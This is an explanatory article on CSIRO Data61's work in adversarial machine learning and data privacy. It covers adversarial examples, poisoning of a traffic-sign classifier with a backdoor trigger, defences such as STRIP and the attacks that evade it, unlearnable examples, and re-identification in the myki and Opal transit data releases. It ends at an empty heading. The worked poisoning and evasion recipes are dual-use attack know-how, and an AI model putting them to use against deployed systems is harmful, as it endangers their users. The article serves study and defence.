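# CSIRO Data61's research on adversarial machine learning, privacy and AI security

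## What Data61 was and which attacks on AI it studied

Data61 was the data and digital research unit of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, from 2015 until 2026. Some of its researchers worked on adversarial machine learning, which studies how attackers can deceive a machine-learning system, corrupt it through its training data or extract personal information from it, and how the system's owner can respond. Others worked on privacy, particularly how an agency can publish or analyse personal records without exposing the people in them. Both were small parts of the unit's work, which also included building robots and modelling bushfires.

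### From NICTA to CSIRO Technology

Data61 resulted from two federal budget decisions in 2014. The government cut CSIRO's funding by A$115 million over four years and announced that it would stop funding National ICT Australia (NICTA), a computing research centre established in 2002, after June 2016. In August 2015 the two bodies confirmed that NICTA would join CSIRO's digital productivity group under the name Data61, led by the technology entrepreneur Adrian Turner. iTnews reported in *NICTA no more as CSIRO takes over* that each side had about 350 staff, with a further 180 affiliates at CSIRO, and that CSIRO had earlier signalled the loss of up to 200 NICTA jobs.

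A new director, Jon Whittle, changed the unit's strategy in 2021. In its *D61 statement* (2021), CSIRO promised about 100 new positions and more investment in AI, and said that up to 70 existing staff were at risk. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, were among the fields that faced cuts or closure, according to the CSIRO Staff Association's *Shock announcement puts nearly seventy Data 61 jobs on the block* (2021). The best-known group affected was the team behind seL4, a highly secure microkernel (the small core of an operating system). iTnews reported in *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* that CSIRO had told the team's members they would move to AI projects or leave. This was a loss to computer security but not directly to AI security, because the team worked on software that people write line by line, while adversarial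 machine learning deals with systems that learn their behaviour from data.

The number of later job losses is less certain. The CSIRO Staff Association, the agency's union, counts about 120 departures from Data61 since July 2024. Its breakdown lists 59 resignations, 42 fixed-term contracts that CSIRO did not renew, 7 retirements and 10 casual staff, a total of 118. The union says CSIRO admitted the figure of 120 in November 2025, hours before a Senate hearing, but a CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm it to the news site InnovationAus in April 2026. The union told a Senate committee that the 120 jobs were roughly 20 per cent of Data61's workforce, as recorded in the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3* on the agency's challenges. That implies a workforce of about 600. Data61's own figure of more than 1,000 in 2025 included affiliates and students.

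Whittle resigned in November 2025, at the same time as the head of CSIRO's manufacturing unit. Liming Zhu, a long-standing research director, became acting head of Data61, according to Information Age's *CSIRO's Data61, manufacturing heads quit*. CSIRO formally consulted staff on merging the two units in March 2026 and told them its decision in April. In a May newsletter, CSIRO (2026) named the combined unit CSIRO Technology, with the Data61 branding "gradually transitioning over time", and said the merger was meant to align the two more closely.

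More cuts may follow. By July 2026, staff had heard that the merger put up to 140 roles at risk. CSIRO's chief executive, Doug Hilton, told the Canberra Times that nobody had made a decision about those roles, and talked about moving people with AI skills to other parts of the agency. The CSIRO Staff Association, the union that reproduced the interview in *Job security fears flare at CSIRO* (2026), called on Hilton to rule out further cuts.

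It is unclear how much these departures affected the security and privacy researchers, because the union broke the numbers down by site and job title, not by research group. Data61 lost 20 people at Clayton in Melbourne and 14 at Marsfield in Sydney, the two sites where most of the cybersecurity group's senior staff work. The job title with the most departures, 28 across Data61, was the early-career research position, which several of the group's postdoctoral fellows hold.

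### The people who did the work

The research came mainly from a machine learning group, an information security and privacy group, and the Cybersecurity and Quantum Systems group. Surya Nepal, who joined CSIRO in 2000, leads the Cybersecurity and Quantum Systems group. He said that in 2025 it had more than 60 scientists and more than 50 doctoral students, in four teams (*The Evolution of Cybersecurity Research at CSIRO*). CSIRO's *Our Staff* page lists over 50 research staff and over 50 students. Within the group, Jason Xue leads an AI Security sub-team. Their colleagues include Derui Wang, who studies backdoors and ways to verify that a model withstands altered inputs, and Chandra Thapa, who works on training methods that leave data with its owners.

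Data61 had nearly one doctoral student for every scientist and was closely tied to the universities, so a paper with its name on it is often a university's paper too. Wang did his doctorate jointly at Data61 and Swinburne University of Technology, and the group's staff page includes a doctoral candidate from the University of Adelaide.

The Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre, a government-backed partnership between industry, universities and public agencies, was one of the group's main partners. Nepal served as the centre's deputy research director and leads one of its research themes, and Kristen Moore, who heads a Data61 team, holds a post there working on ways to deceive intruders. The group's other important partners were defence bodies. By 2018 Data61 was already defining its cybersecurity research problems with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, and by 2025 the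 group's partners also included the Australian and US armies, Google and NVIDIA.

### How a classifier is trained and used

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A car maker might use one to read traffic signs. The camera supplies a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the program receives 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. It returns a score for each of, say, 40 kinds of sign. The scores add up to 1, so they read like probabilities, such as 0.93 for "stop" and 0.04 for "no entry", and the car acts on the sign with the highest score.

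The model turns the picture into scores using a long formula full of adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has millions of weights or more, and their values are set by training rather than chosen by programmers. Engineers collect thousands of photographs and label each with the correct sign. The training program runs a photograph through the formula and computes a penalty called the loss, which is commonly minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct label. A score of 0.9 for the correct sign gives a loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The program uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, makes a small change, and repeats the process over the whole collection many times. The engineers then test the model on labelled photographs that weren't used in training. If it does well enough, they freeze the weights and install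 the model in cars.

This procedure doesn't define a stop sign as a red octagon, so the model can learn to recognise one from any pattern in the photographs that lowers the loss, including a pattern that an outsider has added. The final test measures accuracy only on ordinary photographs, so a good result is no evidence of how the model will handle pictures designed to cause a mistake.

### Where each attack enters

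In a 2018 slide presentation, *Data61 Cybersecurity*, CSIRO's Data61 named poisoning, adversarial examples and model inversion as "new threat vectors". These attacks target the sign reader at different times.

An adversarial example comes in when the car is already on the road. It is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a change *d* to the picture *x* that makes the loss as large as possible, while no pixel value moves by more than a small limit *r*:

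maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ r for every pixel value i

Here f is the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed picture. The attacker uses the same calculus, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss.

A simplified case shows how an invisible change can make a network misread a sign. Suppose the choice between "stop" and "speed limit 100" depends on a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, and every weight has size 0.1. The attacker moves each value by 0.01, which the eye would hardly notice, always in the direction that favours the wrong sign. The sum shifts by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.1. Under the usual rule for turning sums into scores, that shift multiplies the odds of the wrong sign by more than 20. Random noise of the same size typically moves the sum by only about 0.06,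 because it mostly cancels itself out. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often respond to small changes enough like one for the attack to work.

An attacker at the roadside cannot edit the camera's pixels directly, but he can put a sticker on the sign. The sticker is harder to design because it has to keep working as the car approaches and the light changes. However, the attacker can change the pixels it covers by any amount.

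Data poisoning happens earlier, while engineers are still gathering photographs. An attacker changes the training data so that the model learned from it misbehaves. Crude poisoning, such as thousands of wrong labels, makes the model worse at everything, and the final test would probably show it. A backdoor is much harder to notice. Suppose an attacker slips 200 photographs into a collection of 20,000. Each of the 200 shows a stop sign with a small yellow square on it and is labelled "speed limit 100". The model learns to associate the yellow square with that label because doing so lowers the training loss. It still reads clean stop signs correctly and passes its test, but it misreads any stop sign that has the trigger, a yellow square, stuck to it. Data61 researchers and their partners built STRIP to detect this kind of attack.

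Data owners can use the same weakness to protect their data. An unlearnable example is a data item altered before publication so that models trained on it perform badly on clean data. A photographer might publish pictures altered in this way to spoil them as training data for a company that collects them without permission.

Model inversion extracts information about the training data from a finished model. The attacker starts with a grey picture and adjusts it step by step to raise the model's score for one category, until the picture shows roughly what the model associates with that category. For the sign reader, the result is a harmless, blurry stop sign, but in a face recogniser, where each category is one person, the same steps can produce a likeness of that person.

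Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It works because models tend to score the examples they trained on more confidently than new ones. It can harm even the people who contributed photographs to the sign reader. Suppose the car maker collected those photographs from volunteers' dashboard cameras. Somebody who has a picture from one volunteer's camera can submit it to the model and treat a score above, say, 0.99 as a hint that the picture was in the collection, and so that the volunteer took part. Differential privacy addresses this risk by mathematically limiting how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. People can also be identified without a model, when somebody links records stripped of names back to the people they describe.

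Where the training data is kept affects which attacks are possible. In federated learning, the cars would keep their photographs and send only model updates, so there would be no central collection to steal, but any car could send poisoned updates.

Alongside its three threats, Data61 listed some proposed solutions in 2018: game theory, data integrity and provenance, and random projection with noise injection. Provenance is most obviously useful against poisoning, since an engineer who knows where each photograph came from can drop a suspect source. Random projection, which compresses the input through a randomly chosen formula, and added noise both make it harder for an attacker to predict what the model will compute. Game theory treats attacker and defender as players who each respond to the other's best move. The slides report no experiments, so they are evidence of a research agenda,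 not of a working defence. By 2025, Nepal's overview also covered backdoors, red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system) and machine unlearning (removing a record's influence from a model after training).

### Threat models

Any defence against these attacks works against some attackers and fails against others, so researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Suppose the car maker blurs every picture slightly before classifying it, and the blur removes changes of 0.01 per pixel value. The defence may look excellent against an attacker who makes only such changes and doesn't know about the blur. But a sticker survives the blur, and a tiny change designed by an attacker who knows about the blur may survive too, because they can include the blur in the formula and search for a change that still works afterwards.

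Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An insider may have the weights, while an outsider may see only the scores or the final answer. The outsider can still learn a good deal by submitting many pictures, or can train a substitute model and hope that whatever fools it also fools the original. Attackers also differ in their aims, and forcing any error is easier than forcing a specific one, such as making the model read a stop sign as "speed limit 100". In poisoning, it matters how many photographs the attacker can plant, whether they also control the labels, and whether the defender holds the training data or bought a finished model. Privacy risk depends on what the attacker already knows about the person, which is hard to assess because no data publisher can list everything other people know.

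A success rate therefore means little unless its threat model is known, and two defences with different threat models cannot be ranked by their percentages. The same caution applies to a broader claim in Nepal's slides, which describe quantum machine learning, a project with over A$4 million in funding from the Australian Army and the defence innovation agency ASCA, as "highly resilient against adversarial and cyber attacks". It is unclear from this wording whether the attacker knows that the model is a quantum one and has built the altered inputs for it. Many defences of ordinary classifiers looked strong until someone tested them with inputs designed to defeat them.

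## Defences against manipulated inputs and poisoned training data

### Adversarial training and the "vaccine"

A common defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it learns to withstand them. The training program looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

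minimise over f the average of [ the largest L(f(x + d), y) over all changes d no bigger than r ]

In *Monge blunts Bayes* (2019), Cranko, Menon and colleagues from Data61, Google Research, the Australian National University and other universities asked when defending a classifier against manipulated inputs is hopeless. In their model, the attacker can change inputs using a set of allowed transformations but cannot change the labels. The learner picks the best two-class classifier it can from its own allowed set.

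The team's baseline predictor ignores the input and gives each class a probability of one half, so its log loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The attacker defeats the learner, to within a tolerance τ, if even the best classifier has an adversarial loss of at least (1 − τ) times the baseline. With τ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.624. A classifier with that loss on every input would give the right class a probability of only about 0.54.

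The paper's main theorem is a sufficient condition for such a defeat, and for log loss with two equally common classes it is easy to derive. Suppose the classes are handwritten 1s and 3s, and the classifier produces a number h that is positive when it favours "1" and negative when it favours "3". The loss on a 1 is ln(1 + e⁻ʰ), which is never less than 0.693 − h/2. The loss on a 3 is never less than 0.693 + h/2. Averaging the two gives

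loss ≥ 0.693 − G/4

where G is the average h on the altered 1s minus the average h on the altered 3s. If no allowed classifier can achieve a G above 0.277, the loss is at least 0.624 and the attacker has won. More computing power doesn't help the learner, because the bound applies to every classifier in the set. The full theorem extends this to all "proper" losses, meaning those that a predictor minimises by reporting the true probabilities. For a popular subset of them, the attacker can choose the best transformation without knowing which loss the learner uses.

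To make G small, the attacker has to bring the two classes closer together. Suppose the classifier's output can change by at most K times the distance between two inputs, a limit engineers sometimes impose to make a model more robust. The attacker pairs the 1s with the 3s so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, which is an optimal transport problem, and then moves the members of each pair towards each other. G is then at most K times the remaining average distance. The team also proved that an attacker can build a strong transformation by repeating a weak one. If each application shrinks every distance by 10 per cent, 44 applications leave less than 1 per cent of the original distance.

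The experiment with real digits was small. The researchers took 100 1s and 100 3s, each a greyscale image of 8 by 8 pixels, and let the attacker change each image by up to 15, 30, 45 or 60 per cent of the distance between the average 1 and the average 3. At the higher strengths, the altered digits of one class became believable examples of the other. The team then trained logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on clean or attacked digits and tested it on both kinds. These are the log losses that Cranko and colleagues reported, where lower is better:

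| Attack strength | Trained clean, tested clean | Trained attacked, tested clean | Trained clean, tested attacked | Trained attacked, tested attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 45% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The researchers measured robustness only as log loss against their own attacker. Training on attacked digits reduced this loss at the two weaker attack strengths and increased it at the two stronger ones. At 60 per cent, both classifiers did worse on attacked digits than a baseline that ignores its input. The attacker computed its changes before training began, so the researchers did not test the finished classifiers against an attack designed for them. They called these "toy experiments" and mainly emphasised that training against a mild attacker improved performance on clean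 digits.

CSIRO (2019) was much bolder in its public announcement, which compared the method to vaccination. It quoted Richard Nock, one of the paper's authors and the leader of Data61's machine learning group, who said that a small dose of distortion in training makes a model "more robust and immune to adversarial attacks". CSIRO also said the techniques could "withstand very strong attacks". Vaccination is a reasonable analogy for adversarial training, which other researchers had already made popular. But the paper's main theorem concerns when the attacker succeeds, and in the digit experiment the method made results worse only against strong attacks.

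### STRIP: checking each input for a trigger

A car maker that buys its sign reader from a supplier has a different problem, because the model may already contain a backdoor. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), from Data61, Nanjing University of Science and Technology and Deakin University, designed a check that the buyer could run on every incoming picture using only the model's scores. They assumed that the attacker controls the training data and the model, and chooses the trigger's pattern, size and position. They also assumed that the buyer has the finished model and a small set of clean pictures, but has never seen the trigger.

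STRIP exploits the fact that a typical backdoor trigger works on any input, which is what makes backdoors so useful to attackers. In a face recogniser, for example, a pair of black-rimmed glasses could make the model identify every wearer as the same privileged employee. If the model's buyer lays a second picture over a clean one, the model's prediction should become uncertain. If the first picture contains a trigger that survives the overlay, the model should still give the attacker's chosen answer with confidence.

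The check has four steps:

1. Draw N clean pictures at random and blend each one with the incoming picture.
2. Run the model on every blend and compute the entropy of its scores, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the score for category i.
3. Average the N entropies.
4. Flag the incoming picture if the average is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. With two categories, scores of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.08 bits, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy across blends measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether its predictions differ between blends. If a model classified every blend of a clean picture differently but with full confidence, STRIP would raise a false alarm, so it depends on blending to make the model less certain.

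In the main example, the researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They stamped a nine-pixel square in the bottom right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images and labelled them all "7". The resulting model classified 98.86 per cent of clean digits correctly, slightly more than a model without the backdoor, and classified 99.86 per cent of stamped digits as 7. The model's predictions varied when the researchers blended a clean 8 with other digits, but were always 7 when they blended a stamped 8 with the same digits.

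The buyer can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. They compute the average entropy for many clean pictures, assume the values follow a normal distribution, and choose a false rejection rate, which is the share of clean pictures they are willing to flag by mistake. For the MNIST model, the mean was 0.196 bits and the standard deviation 0.074, so a false rejection rate of 1 per cent put the threshold at 0.026 bits. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered pictures that get through.

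When set to wrongly reject 1 per cent of clean inputs, STRIP missed 1.85 per cent of MNIST digits stamped with the square and none of those with a larger, heart-shaped trigger. It missed no triggered images from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories, or from GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs in 43 categories. The abstract's figure of less than 1 per cent is therefore an average, and the result for the square on MNIST is above it. Raising the share of clean digits rejected to 3 per cent reduced the misses for the square to 0.75 per cent. On traffic signs, where speed matters because a car must respond quickly, ten blends were enough, and the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that the model took to produce its ordinary answer.

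Gao and colleagues also tested STRIP against harder attacks. It coped with a nearly invisible trigger (90 per cent transparent), a cartoon cat spread over the whole image, and ten triggers in one model. They then designed an attack to defeat it, adding blends of triggered pictures with random labels to the training data so that the model's predictions for such blends would be uncertain. The backdoor still worked 99.95 per cent of the time, and clean and triggered pictures now had similar entropies, so STRIP could no longer identify which inputs carried the trigger. However, the entropy of clean pictures rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten categories, so a buyer who checked those values would notice that the model was suspicious.

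The researchers conceded that STRIP is not effective against a trigger that works only on certain categories. For example, an attacker who wants a yellow square to affect only stop signs can plant mislabelled stop signs with the square, along with correctly labelled pictures of other signs that also carry it. The model then learns to respond to the combination of square and stop sign, so a blend that obscures the stop sign can also weaken the response. In a CIFAR-10 test with seven vulnerable categories, such a trigger worked on 98.2 per cent of pictures from those categories but on only 19.7 per cent of ships and 12.4 per cent of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered pictures still looked different as groups, but a buyer with no triggered examples would not know what entropy threshold would separate them.

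Later attacks evade STRIP by using triggers that do not simply sit on top of the input and dominate the model's output. *STEP* (2026) reports tests on a speaker-recognition model in which STRIP almost perfectly detected a tone or natural noise added to a recording. The older defences in the comparison, including STRIP, failed when the attack transformed the recording instead. WaNet, a similar attack on images, slightly warps the picture. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), it succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 after poisoning 5 per cent of the training data. It left little trace in the picture but often a clearer one inside the model, which a defence that reads only the final scores cannot examine.

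STRIP is still a standard point of comparison. It was the second most common baseline in the 183 papers on backdoor defences that Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *SoK*. Their review also gives reason to doubt that STRIP's original results would carry over to larger pictures and more categories. Of the defences reviewed, 73 per cent had results only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and in the reviewers' own experiments, methods that worked on MNIST often failed on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. They did not retest STRIP, but they did test Scale-Up, which also checks inputs while the model is in use. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, attacks still succeeded against Scale-Up 49 to 84 per cent of the time on average, depending on how much of the training data was poisoned. A buyer could still reasonably use STRIP as a simple check for stickers and similar triggers,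 but a picture that passes may still carry another kind of trigger.

### Poisoning data to protect it

To protect pictures by turning them into unlearnable examples, the publisher changes each one slightly so that the training loss becomes smaller, the opposite of what an attacker does to make an adversarial example:

minimise over f and d the average of L(f(x + d), y), with no change d bigger than r

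Suppose every dog picture in a collection carries the same faint pattern and every cat picture carries another. The patterns are easier to learn than the animals' appearance, so a model trained on the collection quickly learns to label the pictures by pattern. It then does badly on ordinary pictures, which don't have the patterns.

*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a determined user could still learn from such data. The researchers came from Data61, the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre and the University of Chicago. In their threat model, the publisher does not know which model an unauthorised user will train or how. The user has the altered pictures and their correct labels, but not the exact alterations.

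The researchers first showed that an earlier form of protection was fragile. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on protected CIFAR-10 pictures. Its accuracy on clean pictures was only about 0.1, no better than guessing among ten categories. They then adjusted its weights using 5 to 10 per cent of the clean training pictures, while limiting the total size of the adjustment, and accuracy rose to near 0.8. Low accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence of protection, because a small change to the weights may produce a much better model.

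Their answer was a measure called certified (q, η)-learnability, an upper limit on the accuracy of models near one that the publisher has trained on the protected data, known as the surrogate. The publisher adds random noise with standard deviation σ to all the surrogate's weights, measures accuracy on clean test pictures, and repeats this 1,000 times. If q is 0.9, the publisher could simply read off the accuracy that 90 per cent of these noisy copies do not exceed. But that would cover only noise centred on the surrogate itself. To cover every case in which the centre moves by a distance of up to η, the publisher reads off a higher percentile:

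q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1, the formula gives Φ(1.28 + 1.25), or about 0.994. The publisher takes the accuracy at that percentile and adds an allowance for sampling error to get the limit. On CIFAR-10, the limit for one version of the new protection was 13.7 per cent. A model drawn at random from any of the noise distributions covered has a probability of at least 0.9 of staying within that limit.

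Wang and colleagues also designed new alterations to lower this limit. They randomly disturbed the surrogate's weights while searching for these alterations, so that the alterations would also work on models with similar weights. They reported certified learnability up to 18.9 per cent lower than with rival methods on ImageNet, and measured accuracy up to 54.4 per cent lower on CIFAR-100.

The ImageNet gain is less impressive than it sounds because the certified limits were already only about 1 to 2 per cent, and guessing among the test's 100 categories gives an accuracy of 1 per cent. The CIFAR-100 gain came from an extreme test in which the attacker repaired the model using the clean test pictures. When the attacker instead had 20 per cent of the clean training pictures, a rival method, One-Pixel Shortcut, kept accuracy lower than the new method did.

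The certificate covers only a restricted set of weights because its limit comes from sampling around one surrogate. As η grows, q̄ approaches 1 and the limit depends on rarer noisy copies. With σ = 0.25 and η = 1, the publisher would need to estimate the accuracy that only about one copy in 15 million exceeds. The procedure gives no certificate in this case because 1,000 samples are too few for that estimate. More noise allows a larger η, but it also damages the copies, so the sampling can miss the accurate models that matter most.

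Drawing weights at random is also different from choosing them. Someone who repairs a model uses clean pictures to find a good direction in which to move its weights, and random noise in millions of dimensions is very unlikely to move them the same way. The researchers replied that ten ordinary training runs ended with similar weights, typically differing by about 0.01, which is small compared with the noise. But those weights were still reached by training, not drawn at random. The researchers also tested models outside the certified set, and with 20 per cent of the clean training data they raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 11.6 to 72.4 per cent. The earlier protection allowed 78.6 per cent in the same test, so the new method was a modest improvement against this attacker.

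CSIRO's announcement again claimed more than the paper did. CSIRO (2025) described a mathematical guarantee that holds "even against adaptive attacks or retraining attempts", without mentioning the restriction on weights. It also suggested that social media users could protect their photos before posting to stop AI systems from learning their faces for deepfakes. But the experiments tested classifiers, not image generators, and used one pattern for each category, so the publisher has to know how the eventual user will label the pictures. The paper also notes that a small share of protected pictures in a clean dataset does not hinder training, and one person's photos would probably make up a tiny share of a collection gathered from the web. The announcement did call the method "still theoretical", with results only from a controlled laboratory setting, and mentioned plans to extend it to text,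 music and video.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Singapore Management University have since addressed the problem of mixed data. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, they tried to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. If 70 per cent of the pictures that look a certain way are cats and 30 per cent are dogs, even the best possible classifier will mislabel about 30 per cent of them. The method estimates this overlap between categories from each picture's neighbours, then alters the pictures to increase it, changing each pixel only slightly.

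On CIFAR-10, a model that trained only on the clean half of the data reached 91.16 per cent accuracy. Adding the other half, protected by an earlier method, raised this to 92.51 per cent, so the protected pictures helped the model. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 69.68 per cent with the new method. They did not test CSIRO's method, which looks stronger when every training picture is protected. Accuracy in that case was 11.6 per cent, against 28.1 per cent for the Singapore method in a similar test. The Singapore method guarantees that the alterations will not lower the estimated Bayes error, but it does not guarantee an upper limit on the accuracy of a model that trains on them. When the team applied adversarial training to the protected pictures, accuracy recovered to 74.5 per cent.

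## Differential privacy and the release of personal records

A government agency that publishes records usually wants researchers to learn a lot from them but nothing about any particular person, whereas someone who publishes unlearnable examples wants the data to be useless to whoever collects it. The traditional way to protect privacy in published records is to remove names and other obvious identifiers, but this fails when the rest of a record is distinctive enough to show whose it is.

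### The myki release

In July 2018, Public Transport Victoria gave the organisers of a data science competition three years of records from myki, the state's smartcard ticketing system. Donnellan (2019), writing for CSIRO, put the release at roughly 1.5 billion trips. In *Disclosure of myki travel information* (2019), the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, counted 1.8 billion touch-on and touch-off records from 15.1 million cards. The transport agency had replaced each card's number with a different one, but used the same replacement every time the card appeared. Anyone who recognised one trip could therefore find every other trip made with that card in the data.

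Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, three University of Melbourne researchers, downloaded the data and showed how easily cardholders could be identified. In *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), they started with their own cards, whose recent trip times they could look up online to the second. One rush-hour touch-on time matched 48 cards, and adding a second time left only one. They then looked for an acquaintance who had once boarded a tram with one of them after a seminar. Four cards matched that trip. Two were concession cards and one had hardly any trips, so the fourth had to be his, and he confirmed its expiry date.

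The researchers also found the card of a state politician, Anthony Carbines, who often tweeted about his train journeys. All 18 tweets they checked matched trips on one card. The data showed which cards were parliamentary passes, but the researchers didn't need that detail because three of the tweets fitted no other card of any type.

These cases show that identification was possible, but not how often it would work. OVIC commissioned Data61 to assess the risk across the dataset. Paul Tyler, who led Data61's data privacy team, reported that for more than three in five pairs of scans of a card, the combination of times and stops is unique. This is not the share of passengers an attacker could name, because the attacker must first know about two scans and whose they were. The Victorian government's response team had concluded that the release posed no significant risk because nobody could identify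 a traveller from the dataset alone. But a colleague, a former partner or a stranger reading old tweets may easily have the extra information needed.

OVIC found that the release had breached Victorian privacy law. According to Technology Decisions' *Victoria's PTV breached Privacy Act over myki*, neither of the two departments involved accepted the finding. In its media release, OVIC said the risk to cardholders was by then much lower, partly because of limits on how far back they can search their own travel history. Those limits make it harder to identify people in the data by starting from one's own card, but they don't affect someone who starts from a tweet.

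### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy avoids having to guess what an attacker already knows. Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ. The second number, δ, is a tiny allowance for outputs that break this limit, and it is zero in the strictest form of differential privacy. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.5, no output can be more than 1.65 times as likely with one dataset as with the other.

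The definition also limits membership inference. An attacker who is initially 50 per cent sure that a record is in the data can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure after seeing the output. This limit is 62 per cent for ε = 0.5 but 99.97 per cent for ε = 8, so a large ε may give very little protection in the worst case.

For counts, the usual method is the Laplace mechanism. It adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and sharply peaked at zero, with

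noise scale = sensitivity / ε

Sensitivity is the most that one record can change the answer. Suppose an agency publishes the number of people who used a station on Monday. One person can change this by 1, so ε = 0.5 requires a scale of 2, and the noise will exceed 6 in either direction about 5 per cent of the time. Noise of this size hardly matters at a station with 10,000 passengers, but it makes the figure for a station with three passengers almost meaningless. If the agency counts boardings instead, and one person can board twice, the sensitivity is 2 and the agency needs a scale of 4 to protect that person equally well.

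Privacy budgets add up when an agency publishes several results from the same records, but nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the published results, whatever other information they have.

### The Opal release

Data61 applied differential privacy to trip records from Opal, the public transport smartcard used in Sydney and the rest of New South Wales. In *Differentially Private Release of Public Transport Data*, Asghar, Tyler and Kaafar (2017) described how they prepared two separate weeks of train, bus, ferry and light rail trips for public download. The original records included a card identifier, the exact stops, and times to the minute.

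The team removed the identifiers, grouped times into 15-minute windows and replaced bus stops with postcodes. It separated the trips by day and mode of transport, which gave 56 sets, and made six tables from each. Four of the six tables each listed only tap-on times, tap-on locations, tap-off times or tap-off locations. The other two combined times with locations, one for tap-ons and one for tap-offs. No table linked the start of a trip to its end.

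The team then ran the same algorithm on every table:

1. Count the trips for each entry that occurs in the data, such as a particular station and time window. Skip entries with no trips.
2. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count. The 2 is needed because replacing one trip with another can change two counts.
3. Delete any count that is now below 2 ln(2/δ)/ε + 1.
4. Round the remaining counts and publish them.

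The third step deletes rare entries, so it would have deleted most of the table if the team had kept exact bus stops and minutes. The team said it had grouped the stops and minutes to keep the data useful, not to protect privacy.

Each of the four simpler tables had a budget of 1 and each of the two combined tables had a budget of 2, for a total of 8. With δ set to one in 8 million for each table, the formula gives a cut-off of about 18 for the combined tables and 34 for the others. If 40 people tapped on at a station between 8:00 and 8:15, the combined table might show 41, but if only five did, it would almost certainly omit the entry.

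Asghar and colleagues admitted that a total budget of 8 was higher than usual, and their own paper's examples of suitable values went no higher than 1. The guarantee also applies to each trip separately, so someone who took 20 trips over the two weeks could have a combined budget of 160 in the worst case, which is no real guarantee for their travel as a whole. The team considered this reasonable because it had removed the identifiers and broken the links between trips. That argument is sensible, but it means the release relied partly on removing information as well as on the mathematical guarantee.

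Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, the Melbourne researchers who later investigated myki, assessed the Opal data for the state's transport agency. In *Privacy Assessment of De-identified Opal Data* (2017), they concluded that the agency could reasonably publish it. They thought breaking the links was critical, and that removing small counts also helped a lot.

They also showed that keeping the noise level secret, as Data61 had done until then, served little purpose. The Manly ferry runs between two wharves and taps every passenger off automatically, so the tap-ons and tap-offs for a crossing must match. The published counts differed slightly, for example with 33 tap-ons and 32 tap-offs. The researchers used many such differences to estimate a noise scale of about 1.4.

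Their main technical criticism was that the algorithm did not add noise to zeros. Suppose only one woman ever uses a certain suburban stop at 5am. If the table shows 18 tap-ons there one morning, she must have travelled, because the algorithm would have left a zero unchanged. To expose her this way, the noise would have to raise a count of 1 to 18, which the researchers estimated would happen about twice in a million cases. For a group of 12 people, the estimate was one in 200. The parameters Data61 later published imply a noise scale of 1 for these tables, which makes the chance of exposing a lone traveller at most one in 16 million.

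Comparing tables revealed a little more. One table showed 91 and 41 people leaving ferries at two wharves around midnight, a total of 132, but the table without locations showed 150. The researchers used the timetable to work out that the nearly 18 missing passengers had probably got off at Cremorne Point.

Data61 replied within a month. Asghar, Tyler and Kaafar (2017), in *On the Privacy of the Opal Data Release*, agreed that agencies should publish their algorithms and parameters, but defended the decision to skip zeros. Four columns with 1,000 possible values each have a trillion combinations, too many to add noise to in practice, and doing so would create trips on routes that don't exist. They argued that the total budget already allowed for comparisons between tables, as in the midnight ferry example. The release didn't meet the strictest form of differential privacy, as the Melbourne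 researchers said, but it did meet the weaker form that Data61 claimed in its reply.

Data61 and the Melbourne researchers still disagreed about using the method on other data. The researchers advised against it for more sensitive data, such as complete trips. Data61 answered that the algorithm would protect such data equally well, but would delete so much of it that the result might be of little use.

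### The averaging attack on TableBuilder

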